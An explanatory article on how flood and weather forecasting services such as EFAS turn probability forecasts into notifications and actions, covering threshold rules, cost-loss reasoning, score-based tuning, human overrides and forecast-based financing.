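# Decision thresholds in forecasting systems: how model outputs become automatic decisions, and why forecasters rarely override them

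## From a probability forecast to an automatic decision

A decision threshold is a preset value of a model output at which a decision changes. A flood service may send a warning once its model gives at least a 50% chance of a flood of a certain size. An aid agency may release money once a drought forecast passes a threshold that its staff agreed months earlier, an arrangement known as anticipatory action. People set thresholds in advance because an emergency leaves little time for argument and everyone involved has to know who does what. The drawback is that they make most of the judgements before anyone has seen the particular storm. How well a threshold works depends on the forecast, where the threshold is set, what crossing it triggers, and what the people on duty may do when they disagree with it.

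Flood forecasting is a good example of the whole process from probability forecast to automatic decision. The European Flood Awareness System (EFAS), a European Union service that sends flood forecasts to national and regional authorities across Europe, documents its part of that process unusually well.

### From weather models to a probability

Twice a day, EFAS feeds several weather forecasts into a hydrological model, which calculates river flow from rainfall. Casado Rodríguez, in *EFAS meteorological inputs and flood notifications*, lists four inputs for the 2024 set-up: two single forecasts and two ensembles, one of 51 runs and one of 20. An ensemble is a set of model runs with slightly different starting conditions. Nobody knows the present state of the atmosphere exactly, and small errors grow, so the spread of the runs gives an idea of how uncertain the forecast is. Together, the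 four inputs give EFAS 73 flow forecasts for each river.

The system then compares those futures with a danger level, the flow at which the river counts as being in flood. EFAS uses the flow with a five-year return period. A return period is the average interval between events of at least a given size, so a five-year flood has roughly a 20% chance of occurring in any one year and about a 67% chance of occurring at least once in five years.

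To find the danger levels, EFAS staff run the hydrological model over the observed weather of 1990 to 2023 and take the levels from the simulated flows. Gauge readings would seem the obvious choice, but EUMeTrain (2014), in training slides on EFAS, explains that the simulated levels eliminate systematic bias. If the model puts a river 20% too low, it also puts that river's five-year flow 20% too low, and the comparison still holds. (This works only for errors that the forecast shares with the simulated past. A weather forecast with too little rain in it is still a problem.)

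The simplest way to get a probability is then to count. If 30 of 50 runs exceed the danger level, the chance is 60%. EFAS does something more elaborate, because its four inputs have not performed equally well. A 2024 page of the user guide of EFAS describes how its developers scored each input against past cases with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened:

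BS = (1/T) × Σ (observed − predicted)²

Here T is the number of time steps, and a lower score is better. Each input *i* then gets a weight that grows as its score falls, with *k* a fixed positive exponent:

weight of *i* = BSᵢ⁻ᵏ / Σⱼ BSⱼ⁻ᵏ

The weighted sum is the "total probability". The weighting can affect whether a message goes out. Suppose, as an invented example, that 22 runs of the large ensemble exceed the danger level, along with 16 of the small one and one of the two single forecasts. A plain count gives 39 out of 73, or 53%. With weights of 0.8 for the large ensemble, 0.1 for the small one and 0.05 for each single forecast, the total probability is 47.5%. If the threshold is 50%, a message would go out under the plain count but not under the weighted sum.

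A forecasting system is calibrated if events given a probability of 30% happen about 30% of the time. An ensemble is not automatically calibrated, since all its runs can share a fault and agree on the wrong answer. A good Brier score does not prove calibration either, because the score also rewards forecasts close to 0% or 100%. If floods follow 70% of the forecasts that a model puts at 50%, a threshold set at 50% corresponds to a 70% chance of flooding, which is higher than the people who set it think.

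### From the probability to a message, and from the message to an action

Under the formal rule in the February 2026 user guide of EFAS, an authority gets a notification if the total probability of exceeding the five-year level is at least 50%, the flood is forecast to begin more than 48 hours but less than seven days ahead, and the catchment (the land that drains to the forecast point) is larger than 1,000 km². The 50% is the decision threshold, but the other conditions must also hold. For example, an 80% forecast for a flood tomorrow morning does not qualify, because the flood would begin in less than 48 hours.

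An automatic decision requires choosing two values, as *Forecasting hazards, averting disasters* (Wilkinson, Weingärtner and colleagues, 2018) points out: how bad an event has to be, and how likely. The paper gives the example of 20 mm of rain with a 30% probability. Raising either number makes action rarer. The right probability threshold depends on what acting costs compared with the loss it prevents.

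The EFAS notification is an e-mail that names the country and river basin and gives the predicted start and earliest peak of the flood. EFAS sends one for each event, and the authority then has to follow the forecast on its own. Even this step is not fully automatic, because a duty forecaster activates the notifications, according to EFAS's description of its products.

The e-mail is also not a public warning. It gives authorities expert information to combine with national and local knowledge, and the mandate to warn the public is national, according to correspondence from July 2021 published by FragDenStaat (2021), a German transparency platform. The next step depends on the country. Busker, Rodriguez Castro and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing flood forecasting and early warning systems in northwestern Europe*, describe warning levels that crisis plans link to prepared actions, from closing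 a parking garage to ordering an evacuation.

Once the outcome is known, action followed by the event counts as a hit, the event without action as a miss, and action without the event as a false alarm. Casado Rodríguez reports that formal EFAS notifications are more prone to miss a flood than to raise a false alarm. Even a well-calibrated system with a 50% threshold can produce this pattern, because many floods will have had a forecast probability of 20% or 30% when there was still time to act.

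Busker and colleagues call a flood "missed" if the forecast never exceeded the threshold. But a forecast can exceed the threshold and trigger an e-mail that nobody acts on. Forecasters count this as a hit, even though it is a miss for the people in the flooded street. The terms "hit" and "miss" below refer to whether anyone acted.

### Binding and permitting thresholds

When a threshold is binding, a forecast that reaches it triggers the action without any further decision. For example, according to Wilkinson and colleagues, the Uganda Red Cross used a global flood forecast to trigger the distribution of water purification tablets and waterproof bags once the flood risk reached a predefined level.

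A forecast must cross a permitting threshold before anyone is allowed to act, but crossing it does not require anyone to act. Luxembourg's emergency plans contained such a threshold at the time of the July 2021 floods. *Signals without action* (Da Costa, Ebert and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure for floods. In the red alert phase, the water administration had to notify the national crisis coordination body, which assessed whether the country needed national coordination. The Prime Minister then decided whether to activate the Crisis Unit, which directs evacuation and emergency logistics. On 14 July, the water administration issued its red alert at 17:20 UTC. The Crisis Unit held its first formal meeting at midnight, more than six hours later by the study's count.

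With such a threshold, the response to a flood can fail in two ways. The forecast may stay below the threshold, so nobody is allowed to act, or it may cross the threshold and the person with authority may hesitate or decline to act. In an article republished by the University of Reading, Da Costa argues that the Luxembourg agencies worked in a framework that did not encourage action before the formal trigger, even with credible evidence of growing danger. He also acknowledges that thresholds coordinate the response, clarify the chain of command and reduce needless disruption. Requiring a person to decide after the threshold is crossed can prevent some false alarms, but it takes time and does not help when the forecast for a flood never reaches the threshold.

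A threshold can be binding for one action but not for the next. Busker and colleagues describe an example from the Netherlands, where a probability above 60% for an orange or red weather warning leads the meteorological institute to call a meeting with railway, traffic and crisis organisations. The institute's operational lead then decides on the warning after hearing the group's advice, which the institute always follows in practice.

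### Degrees of automation

Wilkinson and colleagues reviewed more than 25 schemes for acting on forecasts in a study for the Overseas Development Institute (ODI), a British think tank. They classify the main humanitarian agencies by how much people still have to decide after the forecast arrives. The table follows their classification and adds a column showing what happens if everyone stays silent, which I think is the quickest way to tell the arrangements apart.

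| Arrangement | Effect of crossing the line | If nobody decides | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advice | Experts discuss the forecast | No action | Start Network |
| Check before action | Staff compare the trigger with conditions on the ground | No action | Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) |
| Default with a stop | Action begins, with a chance to halt it before the large costs | Action continues | An option in the review, with no agency named |
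| No person | Funding and prepared action follow | Action | Red Cross and Red Crescent |

The Start Network, a group of aid organisations, had no automation at all in 2018. Its members turned an alert into a funded plan within 72 hours, and decided each time whether to act and how much to spend. FAO checked its triggers with national and regional experts before starting work. The Red Cross and Red Crescent settled triggers, actions and targeting in advance, and once the forecast reached the line the funding followed automatically. The World Food Programme had tested both automatic and non-automatic schemes. (These are arrangements of 2018, and the agencies may have changed them since.)

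Hurricane Irma illustrates the case for automation. Members of the Start Network began discussing the storm a week before landfall, but uncertainty about where it would hit delayed action. However, several of the practitioners whom Wilkinson and colleagues interviewed stressed the value of human judgement in following a crisis and choosing a response on the ground. One compromise is to let the action go ahead by default but allow it to be stopped. In the version that the review mentions, the action halts if later forecasts put the risk back below the threshold. A named person could instead have the power to stop it, and the action would still go ahead if that person did nothing.

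### Overrides and adjusted forecasts

An override is a decision that departs from the threshold rule. It is upward when someone acts although the forecast has not crossed the threshold, and downward when someone holds back although it has. Both kinds can occur under a binding threshold, but only upward overrides can occur under a purely permitting one, because that rule leaves people free not to act after the crossing. Such cases are easy to miscount. For example, the hours before Luxembourg's Crisis Unit met were a delay, not a downward override.

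An override is not necessarily a breach of duty. Belgium's meteorological institute issues a warning of a given colour if more than 65% of the ensemble runs exceed the rainfall threshold over more than a quarter of a province, but Busker and colleagues note that its forecasters may deviate from this guideline because of the expected impact. The position is less clear in England. For *Are we talking just a bit of water out of bank?*, Arnal, Anspoks and colleagues (2020) interviewed six duty officers of the Environment Agency, which is responsible for flood warning. For thunderstorm rain, which the models handle badly, officers might override upward by warning on the "reasonable worst case" scenario, although one of them called this "technically against procedure".

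Some rules include their own exceptions. If a forecast fails the formal conditions but its total probability is at least 40%, EFAS sends an informal notification with a comment that explains why. An older description by the European Environment Agency lists "any other doubt" among the criteria. An officer who uses such a clause is following the rule, but may be making the same judgement as in an override.

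In forecast adjustment, someone edits the forecast's inputs or outputs but leaves the threshold rule unchanged. One English officer said of the forecasts for certain slow rivers that "you always delay it by a day and drop the peak by a bit". This may well be right, because an officer who has watched a river for years can know about an error that the model's developers have not fixed, and correcting it should improve the forecast.

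Correcting a forecast before applying the warning rule can hide an override from the record. Suppose a hypothetical river has a warning line at 4.0 m and the model forecasts 4.1 m. If the officer accepts the forecast but declines to warn, a log of decisions can show the downward override. If the officer first lowers the forecast to 3.9 m, there is still no warning, but the log shows a forecast below the line and a correctly applied rule. Similarly, a forecaster who raises a forecast until it crosses the line changes the decision without a recorded override.

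Adjustments can also add up. Another of the English officers worried that the forecaster and the warning officer might each apply their own interpretation and end up too low. If each lowered a forecast of 4.3 m by 0.2 m, it would still be above the threshold after the first correction but below it after the second. Arnal and colleagues report that the Environment Agency's database of past warnings does not include the forecasts officers had when they issued each warning, so it would not reveal this problem. To distinguish adjustments from overrides, a service has to keep the original model output, the edited forecast and the decision.

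### Who forecasts, who decides and who writes the rule

In England, a forecasting officer processes the model output, and a warning officer judges the effects on the ground and decides whether to warn. In some areas, though, the forecasting officer tells the warning officer when to issue a warning. Luxembourg separated forecasting from decision-making much more. The weather service and the water administration issued forecasts and alerts, the Prime Minister decided on the Crisis Unit, and the thresholds came from emergency plans that the government had adopted by decree in 2015 and 2019.

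Whoever writes the rule can change the threshold for every later case, which neither a forecaster nor a decision-maker can do on the night. An earlier formal EFAS rule required a 30% probability in three consecutive model runs, agreement from one of two single forecasts, and a catchment larger than 2,000 km². Replacing those criteria with a 50% total probability and a 1,000 km² catchment threshold changed the rule but did not override it in any particular case. In the Red Cross schemes, people exercise nearly all their judgement while the rule is being set. Experts help define the trigger, other expert bodies review it, and no one reconsiders it once the forecast arrives.

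Forecasters may rarely override a threshold because they lack the authority to do so. Luxembourg's weather service, for example, could issue a warning but could not activate an emergency plan by itself. A forecaster there who thought the threshold was in the wrong place could tell colleagues or revise the forecast, but someone else decided whether to act.

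## How the threshold is set

A threshold is in the right place if acting on forecasts just above it does more good than harm on average, and acting on forecasts just below it does not. A service can calculate that point if it can estimate the cost of acting and the cost of the loss that acting would prevent. Otherwise, it usually picks the threshold that would have worked best on past forecasts, which requires deciding how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one miss.

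### The cost-loss rule

Suppose that protecting a warehouse from a flood costs C, and that the protection prevents a loss of L. An owner who acts pays C whether or not the flood comes. An owner who does not act loses L if the flood comes and nothing if it stays away, so at a flood probability of p the expected loss is p × L. Acting is cheaper on average if

p × L > C, or p > C/L

The threshold is therefore the cost-loss ratio, C/L. If C is 20,000 and L is 100,000, the owner should act once the probability exceeds 20%.

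A 50% threshold is expensive for this owner. At a forecast of 35%, doing nothing has an expected cost of 35,000, while acting costs 20,000, so waiting for 50% costs an extra 15,000 on average. Over twenty such forecasts without protection, there would be about seven floods and 700,000 of damage. Protecting the warehouse all twenty times would cost 400,000, even though about thirteen would be false alarms.

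Small errors in the threshold matter much less. The wrong decision at probability p costs the difference between p × L and C, which is only 2,000 at a forecast of 22%. With a threshold of 25% instead of 20%, the owner loses at most 5,000 on any one forecast, compared with 30,000 for a threshold of 50%. Rough estimates of C and L are often good enough if they are not wrong by a factor of two or three.

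The rule requires calibrated probabilities because it compares costs with the real chance of a flood. It also requires known losses, but people disagree about the monetary value of a death. L is the loss that acting would prevent, which may be much less than the total damage. If the protection saves only half the goods, L falls to 50,000 and the threshold doubles to 40%. Because the rule is based only on averages, an owner whom one flood would bankrupt has good reason to act below 20%.

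Finally, the rule assumes a single action that the owner must take now or never. In practice, another forecast usually arrives within hours. Suppose today's forecast is 35%, and tomorrow's has a 40% chance of being 80% and a 60% chance of being 5%. If the owner can still protect everything tomorrow, waiting costs 11,000 on average. This includes 8,000 in spending on protection after an 80% forecast and 3,000 in flood losses after a 5% forecast. That is less than the 20,000 she would pay to act today, so she should wait even though the forecast is above the threshold. But if she could save only half the goods tomorrow, waiting would cost 27,000 on average, and she should act today.

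### Pricing a flood: the Environment Agency's guide

*Decision-making with probabilistic flood forecasts* (Dale and Wicks, 2013), a guide for the Environment Agency, applies the cost-loss rule to English flood defences. Its methods are meant as illustrations, not fixed procedures. In the simplest example, an action costs £10,000 and prevents £50,000 of damage, so the threshold is 20%.

Most of the work goes into estimating those two numbers. In one of the guide's worked examples, warning a community with 15 homes at risk costs about £10,000, of which only £1,200 is the agency's own staff time. Other organisations and the public bear the rest. The example assumes that half of the 100 people warned spend £100 each on protecting themselves.

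On the other side of the ratio, the guide estimates damage at £12,720 per home and multiplies it by 2.6 to cover businesses, infrastructure, health and other losses, which gives almost £500,000 for the 15 homes. It assumes that people with less than eight hours' notice prevent only 9% of this damage, so the benefit of a warning is about £45,000 and the threshold is 22%. With more than eight hours' notice, it assumes they prevent 19%, which would lower the threshold to about 11% if the costs were the same. The best threshold can therefore differ between lead times even if the forecast is equally good at both.

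Closing a sluice is different because it keeps the water out altogether. In the guide's example, closing it costs £6,000 and has a benefit of £300,000, so the threshold is 2%. Each run in a 24-run ensemble counts for about 4%, so the rule amounts to closing the sluice if any run shows a flood.

In the Thames Barrier example, which covers nine riverside areas in west London, the threshold depends heavily on how high the river must rise before it enters people's homes. Dale and Wicks did not know this height exactly. They estimated the benefit of a closure from past high-water events and used an indicative cost of £100,000 per closure. Assuming a height of 0.4 m above the bank, with a 0.3 m allowance for error, the average benefit was £630,000 and the threshold was 16%. At 1.0 m, the benefit fell to £300,000 and the threshold rose to 33%, or to 50% without the allowance for error. With a forecast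 of 30%, the barrier would close under the first set of assumptions and stay open under the other two.

A single cost-loss ratio also treats every flood above the danger level as equally bad. For costly decisions, the guide therefore proposes estimating the damage in each ensemble run and comparing the average with the cost of acting. In its example for the Colne Barrier in Essex, nine of 24 runs exceeded 3.3 m, the level at which flooding starts. One exceeded it by 2 mm, with £25,561 of damage, and another by 42 mm, with £513,820. Counting the runs above 3.3 m would give these two equal weight. The average damage over all 24 runs was £101,144, compared with £4,000 for closing the barrier. This method can justify acting on a small chance of a very bad flood, or not acting on a large chance of a trivial one.

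For cheap preparations, the guide relies on local judgement. At the Colne Barrier, it suggests informal checks on staff availability if one run in 24 exceeds the flood level, and formal checks if three do. On 2 November 2010, six and a half days before the possible surge, eight runs exceeded that level, which would have been enough to trigger both kinds of check.

Dale and Wicks suggest a factor of safety where the forecasts are unreliable, for example lowering a 20% threshold to 10%. They acknowledge that this may produce more false alarms as well as more hits. Lowering the threshold suits a model that underestimates flood probabilities. If a model overestimates them, correcting for the error would raise the threshold.

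### Tuning on past forecasts

A single cost-loss ratio would be hard to justify for EFAS because its notifications go to authorities with different rivers, defences and budgets. The usual alternative is to tune the threshold on past cases. Developers take archived forecasts or hindcasts (forecasts that the current model produces for past dates), try each possible threshold, and count the hits, misses and false alarms. They then need a score that combines the three counts.

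EFAS developers have used the F-beta score. It combines precision, the share of warnings that a flood followed, with recall, the share of floods that had a warning:

F = (1 + β²) × hits / [(1 + β²) × hits + β² × misses + false alarms]

One miss weighs as much as β² false alarms, so a miss counts the same as a false alarm when β = 1, four times as much when β = 2, and about half as much when β = 0.7. The score excludes the many days with neither a warning nor a flood. This is useful for rare events, where a service could otherwise score well by never warning anyone.

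For calibrated probabilities there is a simple formula for the threshold with the highest F. Let H be the number of hits, N the number of warnings and E the number of floods. There are then E − H misses and N − H false alarms, and the score simplifies to

F = (1 + β²) × H / (β² × E + N)

Now add one more warning, for a case with flood probability p. On average this adds p to H and 1 to N, while E stays the same. The top of the fraction grows by (1 + β²) × p and the bottom by 1. Adding to the top and bottom of a fraction raises it only if the ratio of the two additions is larger than the fraction itself. The extra warning therefore improves the score if (1 + β²) × p > F. The developers should keep adding warnings, starting with the most probable floods, until this no longer holds. At that point F has reached its best attainable value, F*, and the threshold is

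p* = F*/(1 + β²)

(With few cases the result is only approximate, because the derivation works with averages.)

β therefore sets the trade-off between misses and false alarms. If the best attainable score were 0.6 in each case, the threshold would be 48% for β = 0.5, 30% for β = 1 and 12% for β = 2. With β = 1, the threshold cannot exceed 50%, and it reaches 50% only for a perfect forecast.

A threshold of 30% is right for someone whose preventable loss is about 3.3 times the cost of acting, so choosing β is an indirect way of choosing a cost-loss ratio. But this implied ratio changes when the forecast improves. If a better model raised F* from 0.6 to 0.8, the threshold for β = 1 would rise from 30% to 40%, even if the cost of acting and the preventable loss stayed the same. Under the cost-loss rule, a better model produces fewer wrong decisions without changing the threshold. A service that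 knows its costs even roughly should therefore use them to set the threshold, and use past forecasts to check the calibration.

### The EFAS rules

EFAS changed its rules for river floods in 2024. The older formal rule still applied during the Luxembourg floods of July 2021.

| Condition | Older formal rule | Current formal rule | Current informal rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of exceeding the five-year level | At least 30% in one of the two ensembles, in three consecutive forecasts | At least 50% total probability | At least 40% total probability |
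| Support from single forecasts | At least one of two above the five-year level | Not required separately | Not required separately |
| Start of the flood | 2 to 10 days ahead | More than 2 and less than 7 days ahead | Can be less than 2 days ahead |
| Catchment | At least 2,000 km² | More than 1,000 km² | More than 500 km² |

The present rule, with its 50% threshold, is harder to trigger than the older 30% rule in some cases but faster in others, so the two percentages are not comparable. A steady 35% in one ensemble, with a single forecast in agreement, could trigger the older rule but would not by itself trigger the present one. If the probability jumps from 10% to 60%, the present rule can trigger a notification at once, whereas the older rule required two more forecasts, which took another 24 hours because EFAS runs twice a day.

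Bartholmes, Thielen and colleagues assessed two years of early EFAS forecasts and found that taking previous forecasts into account increased skill, which was evidence for waiting. One question behind the new rule was whether that gain was still worth a day's delay after years of upgrades.

The EFAS user guide notes that informal notifications can be as accurate as formal ones, and that those with a short lead time can be more accurate. The "informal" label therefore doesn't mean that a flood is unlikely.

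EFAS applies a stricter test to pre-tasking, an early request for satellite mapping of the flood. According to the EFAS guide page, the total probability of exceeding the 20-year level must be above 50%, the flood must generally start within 24 to 36 hours, and a notification must already have gone out. Staff also consider whether the forecast is persistent, whether the model has performed well on that river, and whether reservoirs affect the flow.

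### How EFAS arrived at 50%

In *A skill assessment of the European Flood Awareness System notifications* (2023), Casado Rodríguez, Carton De Wiart and colleagues asked how best to combine the weather inputs, which probability threshold to use, whether the three-forecast condition helped, and whether EFAS could include smaller catchments. They had forecasts for more than 2,300 stations and 1,327 floods between October 2020 and October 2022.

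The team identified those floods by running the hydrological model on observed weather rather than using gauge readings, and counted a flood whenever the simulated flow exceeded the five-year level. This gave them far more cases than reports from authorities would have, but the study therefore tested whether the forecasts matched the model's own later reconstruction. If the model handles a river badly in both the forecast and the reconstruction, the error does not show up as a miss.

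The project's code repository, *EFAS skill assessment*, describes the search. For each of four ways of combining the inputs, the code tries a range of probability thresholds and persistence conditions (such as two forecasts out of three) to find the combination with the highest F-beta score. It does this on one group of stations and checks the result on another. By default it optimises for a lead time of 60 hours and a catchment of 2,000 km², although the rule EFAS adopted covers lead times up to seven days and catchments down to 1,000 km².

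β defaults to 1, but the repository's description does not give the value behind the final 50% rule. The formula above suggests that β = 1 alone cannot explain the rule, because 50% would then be the best threshold for a calibrated forecast only if the forecast were perfect. With β = 0.7, a 50% threshold would be best if F* were about 0.75, and with β = 0.5 if F* were about 0.63. The developers may have used a β below 1, or the total probabilities may have been too high. A setting for near-ties could also have contributed. If several thresholds score almost equally well, the code can pick the one at which precision and recall are closest, which may be higher than the best-scoring threshold.

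A β below 1 would fit the reported pattern of more misses than false alarms. National weather services often have more false alarms than misses. *Probabilistic short-range forecasts of high-precipitation events* (Bouttier and Marchal, 2024) gives a ratio of about six false alarms per miss at Météo-France around 2020, and cites an estimate of three to five for the United States Storm Prediction Center. An early notice to experts does not have to follow the same policy as a public warning, but e-mailing experts takes little effort, which is normally a reason for a lower threshold.

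### What a lower β did to the flash-flood threshold

The value judgement is easier to see in EFAS's separate rule for flash floods. For version 5, EFAS staff tested thresholds on the 2022 forecasts in steps of ten percentage points. With β = 1, the best threshold for exceeding the five-year level one to two days ahead was 10%. Authorities had complained about false alarms, so the staff tried lower values of β. With β = 0.7, the best threshold was 20%.

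They then looked at the counts themselves and concluded that even at 20% the authorities would not accept so many false alarms. They recommended 30%, the threshold already in use, although it had a slightly lower score, fewer hits and more misses. If the probabilities were calibrated, a 10% threshold would suit someone whose preventable loss is ten times the cost of acting, and a 30% threshold would suit someone whose preventable loss is just over three times that cost.

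The staff had good reason to listen, because a low threshold doesn't help authorities that stop reading the e-mails. But EFAS invites authorities to respond to each notification they receive, and a missed flood produces no notification. The people who receive false alarms are therefore better represented in the feedback than the people a missed flood would harm.

### How well the notifications perform

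EFAS bulletins from 2024 report that about 65% of formal notifications matched an observed flood, but this figure covers only the 23% of notifications on which authorities gave feedback. Confirmed hits therefore made up about 15% of all notifications, and the true share could be anywhere from 15% to 92%, depending on the outcomes of the other 77%. It is probably not near either end, but authorities may be more likely to respond when a flood has occurred, which would make 65% too high.

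Even an exact figure would be hard to compare with the 50% threshold. EFAS planned to introduce the current rule in August 2024, so much of the feedback may concern the older one. A calibrated system that notifies only at 50% or above should have a hit share above 50%, because many of its forecasts will be well above the threshold. The hit share also leaves out floods that had no notification, so it doesn't measure misses.

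Case studies can fill part of the gap. *European flood awareness system*, a technical assessment of EFAS during the floods in northern Germany in December 2023 and January 2024, found that the service did well overall. EFAS issued 11 formal notifications, five informal ones and one for a flash flood. A count of formal notifications alone would have left out the six issued outside the formal rule.

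### The best threshold depends on the score and the lead time

Bouttier and Marchal tested how the choice of score affects the threshold, using a 17-run ensemble from Météo-France. For forecasts of more than 4 mm of rain in six hours, the best threshold was 30% under the equitable threat score, which gives similar weight to misses and false alarms and corrects for hits expected by chance. Under the F-beta score with β = 2, it was 12% for the same forecasts. A forecast of 20% would therefore lead to a warning only under the F-beta score.

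They also found that, for the equitable threat score, any threshold between 25% and 35% did almost as well as the best value, 30%. As in the warehouse example, results change little near the best threshold, so the choice of score matters much more than the choice between 28% and 32%.

The Hanssen-Kuipers score, which the EFAS tuning study listed alongside F-beta, leads to a much lower threshold for rare events. It is the share of floods that had a warning minus the share of non-floods that had one. When floods are rare, there are so many non-floods that each false alarm barely lowers the score. If the forecast probabilities are calibrated, an extra warning therefore improves the score whenever a flood is more likely than usual. For a five-year flood on a given day, that threshold is far below 1%.

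The ensemble in the French study was not exactly calibrated, and the error was large for heavy rain. For more than 30 mm of rain in six hours within a 30 km radius, the best threshold at β = 2 was 18%. It caught 56% of events, and 83% of the warnings were false. Those figures imply a score of about 0.38, which would put the threshold near 8% if the probabilities were calibrated, so an output of 18% corresponded to a real chance of roughly 8%. Tuning the threshold corrected for this automatically, but anyone who compared the raw 18% with a cost-loss ratio would have been misled.

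The formula for p* also implies that the best threshold should fall as lead time grows, because forecasts further ahead are usually worse and so have a lower F*. For β = 1, a drop in F* from 0.7 to 0.4 would lower the threshold from 35% to 20%. Casado Rodríguez reports that formal EFAS notifications are more skilful at shorter lead times and in larger catchments. A threshold tuned on large catchments at a lead time of 60 hours is therefore probably too high, by the same score, for a smaller river six days ahead. The EFAS code includes an exploratory search for separate thresholds by lead time and catchment size, but the adopted rule uses a single threshold.

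Bouttier and Marchal found that the best threshold hardly changed for forecasts between 9 and 36 hours ahead. This is consistent with the formula, because the skill of their forecasts hardly changed over that range either, but it is weak evidence about forecasts two to seven days ahead. The best threshold did vary with the type of event. In autumn 2022 it was nearly twice as high for rain over 24 hours as for rain over one hour, but from May to July 2023 the difference almost disappeared. Slow and fast rivers may therefore need different thresholds in some seasons, which is hard to write into a fixed rule.

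The danger level may also need adjusting. *Range-dependent thresholds for global flood early warning* compared fixed flow levels with levels recalculated for each week of the forecast in the Global Flood Awareness System, the worldwide counterpart of EFAS. The fixed levels were consistent with the forecasts over the whole 30-day range in only 30% to 40% of the river network. Elsewhere, the flow labelled as a five-year flood was not equally rare in the model's first week and its later weeks.

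### Who makes the choice, and who can see it

In the Environment Agency's guide, a local flood specialist estimates the costs and benefits in advance and a manager reviews the estimates. Dale and Wicks allow about two days of the specialist's time for a threshold based on a cost-loss ratio, and half a day for one based on judgement. They also suggest asking communities, "at what probability of flooding would you like to be warned?" Residents are well placed to answer because they bear most of the burden of false alarms and suffer most of the damage.

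During a flood, the guide's proposed display shows the duty officer the forecast probability, the threshold and the peak of each ensemble run. For the most detailed method, it also shows the average damage next to the cost of acting. An officer at the Thames Barrier using a 16% threshold from a simpler method would see that figure, but not that a different assumption about doorstep height could have made it 33%. The guide allows about five minutes to consider "softer" factors, such as a music festival on the flood plain or a recent run of false alarms, and asks officers to record their reasons if they overrule the recommendation. To judge whether a festival justifies acting at 12%, an officer needs to know how many people were already counted in setting the 16% threshold.

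In EFAS, the developers choose the score and β, and the authorities influence the result through their feedback. The code is public, so forecasters can look up how the tuning works. The user guide's page on formal notifications gives the 50% threshold but not the weight on misses or the number of floods that a lower threshold would have caught.

The map that forecasters use also has thresholds. Besides its fixed stations, EFAS creates temporary reporting points on rivers where it forecasts a flood. A 2024 draft of the EFAS guide sets minimum probabilities for these points, including 50% for the two-year level and 40% for the five-year level. A river with a 35% chance of a five-year flood could therefore lack a temporary point unless it met another minimum, even though 35% is well above the warehouse owner's 20% threshold for acting.

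## How an action is tied to the threshold

A well-placed threshold achieves nothing if nobody acts when the forecast crosses it. In 2008 and 2009, emergency responders in England and Wales received pilot alerts for extreme rainfall. *Forecast-based financing* (Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2015) reports that 86% of the responders said the alerts were useful, but only 59% reported doing anything in response to the advisories. The responders were still developing their own plans for responding to alerts.

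To tie an action to a threshold, an organisation has to decide in advance what the action is, who pays for it and who carries it out. It can set up this link with anything from an internal procedure to software. These methods differ mainly in who can still stop the action once the forecast crosses the threshold, and how late they can do so.

### Procedures, laws, contracts and software

A standard operating procedure specifies a forecast level, an action, its cost and the person responsible. In the version that Coughlan de Perez and colleagues propose, that person acts every time the forecast reaches the level. Staff have to follow the procedure only because their employer requires it, so a senior manager can call the action off at any point before it is complete. Stopping gets harder as the action proceeds. A lorry full of water purification tablets can turn round, but an evacuation is hard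 to undo once people have left home.

A legal emergency plan can impose duties that a manager has no power to waive, but those duties may cover only some of the steps. In Luxembourg, the water administration had to pass on its red alert, but the Prime Minister could then delay everything that followed by not deciding. Anyone who drafts or judges such a plan should check, for each step, whether the official "must" or "may" act.

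A funding agreement commits the donor in advance to pay an approved sum when a trigger is met. The donor can then stop a payment only by breaking the agreement or letting it expire. The agreement does not guarantee that the aid agency will be ready to spend the money.

Insurance separates payment from action even more clearly. In Piura, in northern Peru, insurers developed a policy against El Niño floods. It paid out according to the sea surface temperature in November and December, before the floods expected between February and April. Firms such as lenders and fertiliser suppliers bought it and chose how much to insure, up to a cap. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues think it was probably the first insurance of this kind to win regulatory approval. Once the temperature passes the agreed value, the insurer owes the money even if it doubts that a flood is coming. The firm can spend the money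 on moving its stock to higher ground or on anything else.

Software can carry out the action itself, which matters most when a person would not have time to act. Suppose a railway connects its trains' brakes to an earthquake alarm, and the strong shaking arrives ten seconds after the alarm. A controller who took five seconds to read the screen and five more to decide would use all ten seconds before the train began to slow. When the brakes are automatic, a person can prevent the braking only by changing the settings or switching off the system beforehand. That is acceptable if a false alarm delays passengers by a few minutes and a missed earthquake could derail a train. Automating an action that nobody could reverse would be much harder to justify.

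### The 2015 proposal for forecast-based financing

Floods and droughts usually leave enough time for people to decide, but humanitarian agencies often had no money to spend until after the disaster. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues cite a review finding that only about 12% of disaster funding over 20 years went to reducing risk beforehand. They propose forecast-based financing, which combines standard operating procedures with a fund that pays out as soon as the forecast reaches a threshold.

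The planners start with a list of possible actions and remove those that would take too long. Nobody can build a drainage canal on a forecast for the next few days, but a team could clear an existing canal on a seasonal forecast. They then compare costs and benefits, using a version of the cost-loss rule with an additional term, ΔC, for the extra cost of acting in vain. This might be the cost of returning supplies to a warehouse, or the damage to the agency's reputation. If R is the share of triggering forecasts that a disaster follows, their condition simplifies to

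R × L > C + (1 − R) × ΔC, or R > (C + ΔC)/(L + ΔC)

For the warehouse owner with C = 20,000 and L = 100,000, counting the embarrassment of each false alarm as an extra cost of 10,000 raises the threshold from 20% to 27%. Counting it as 50,000 would raise the threshold to 47%.

R in the paper's table is an average over every forecast at or above the threshold, so very strong forecasts can hide weak ones. Suppose a trigger responds to ten forecasts of 70% and ten of 10%. About 40% of them will precede a flood, which passes the 27% test, but acting on the 10% forecasts still loses money. The threshold should depend on the weakest forecasts that would trigger the action.

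In the case study areas for the English and Welsh alerts, flooding followed nine of 36 advisories, or 25%. Responders had said they could do little more than raise awareness if fewer than 70% of alerts proved correct. But at 25%, an action is worthwhile if it costs less than a quarter of the loss it prevents and a false alarm adds no extra cost. A flood drill might meet that condition, but an evacuation probably would not.

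The fund also needs a budget. Its average yearly cost is the expected number of activations per year times C, plus the expected number of false alarms per year times ΔC. For example, suppose an action costs €20,000 and the forecast triggers it once every four years on average. If half the activations are false alarms that cost an extra €4,000 each, the average cost is €5,500 a year. The fund still needs at least €20,000 available whenever the trigger is reached.

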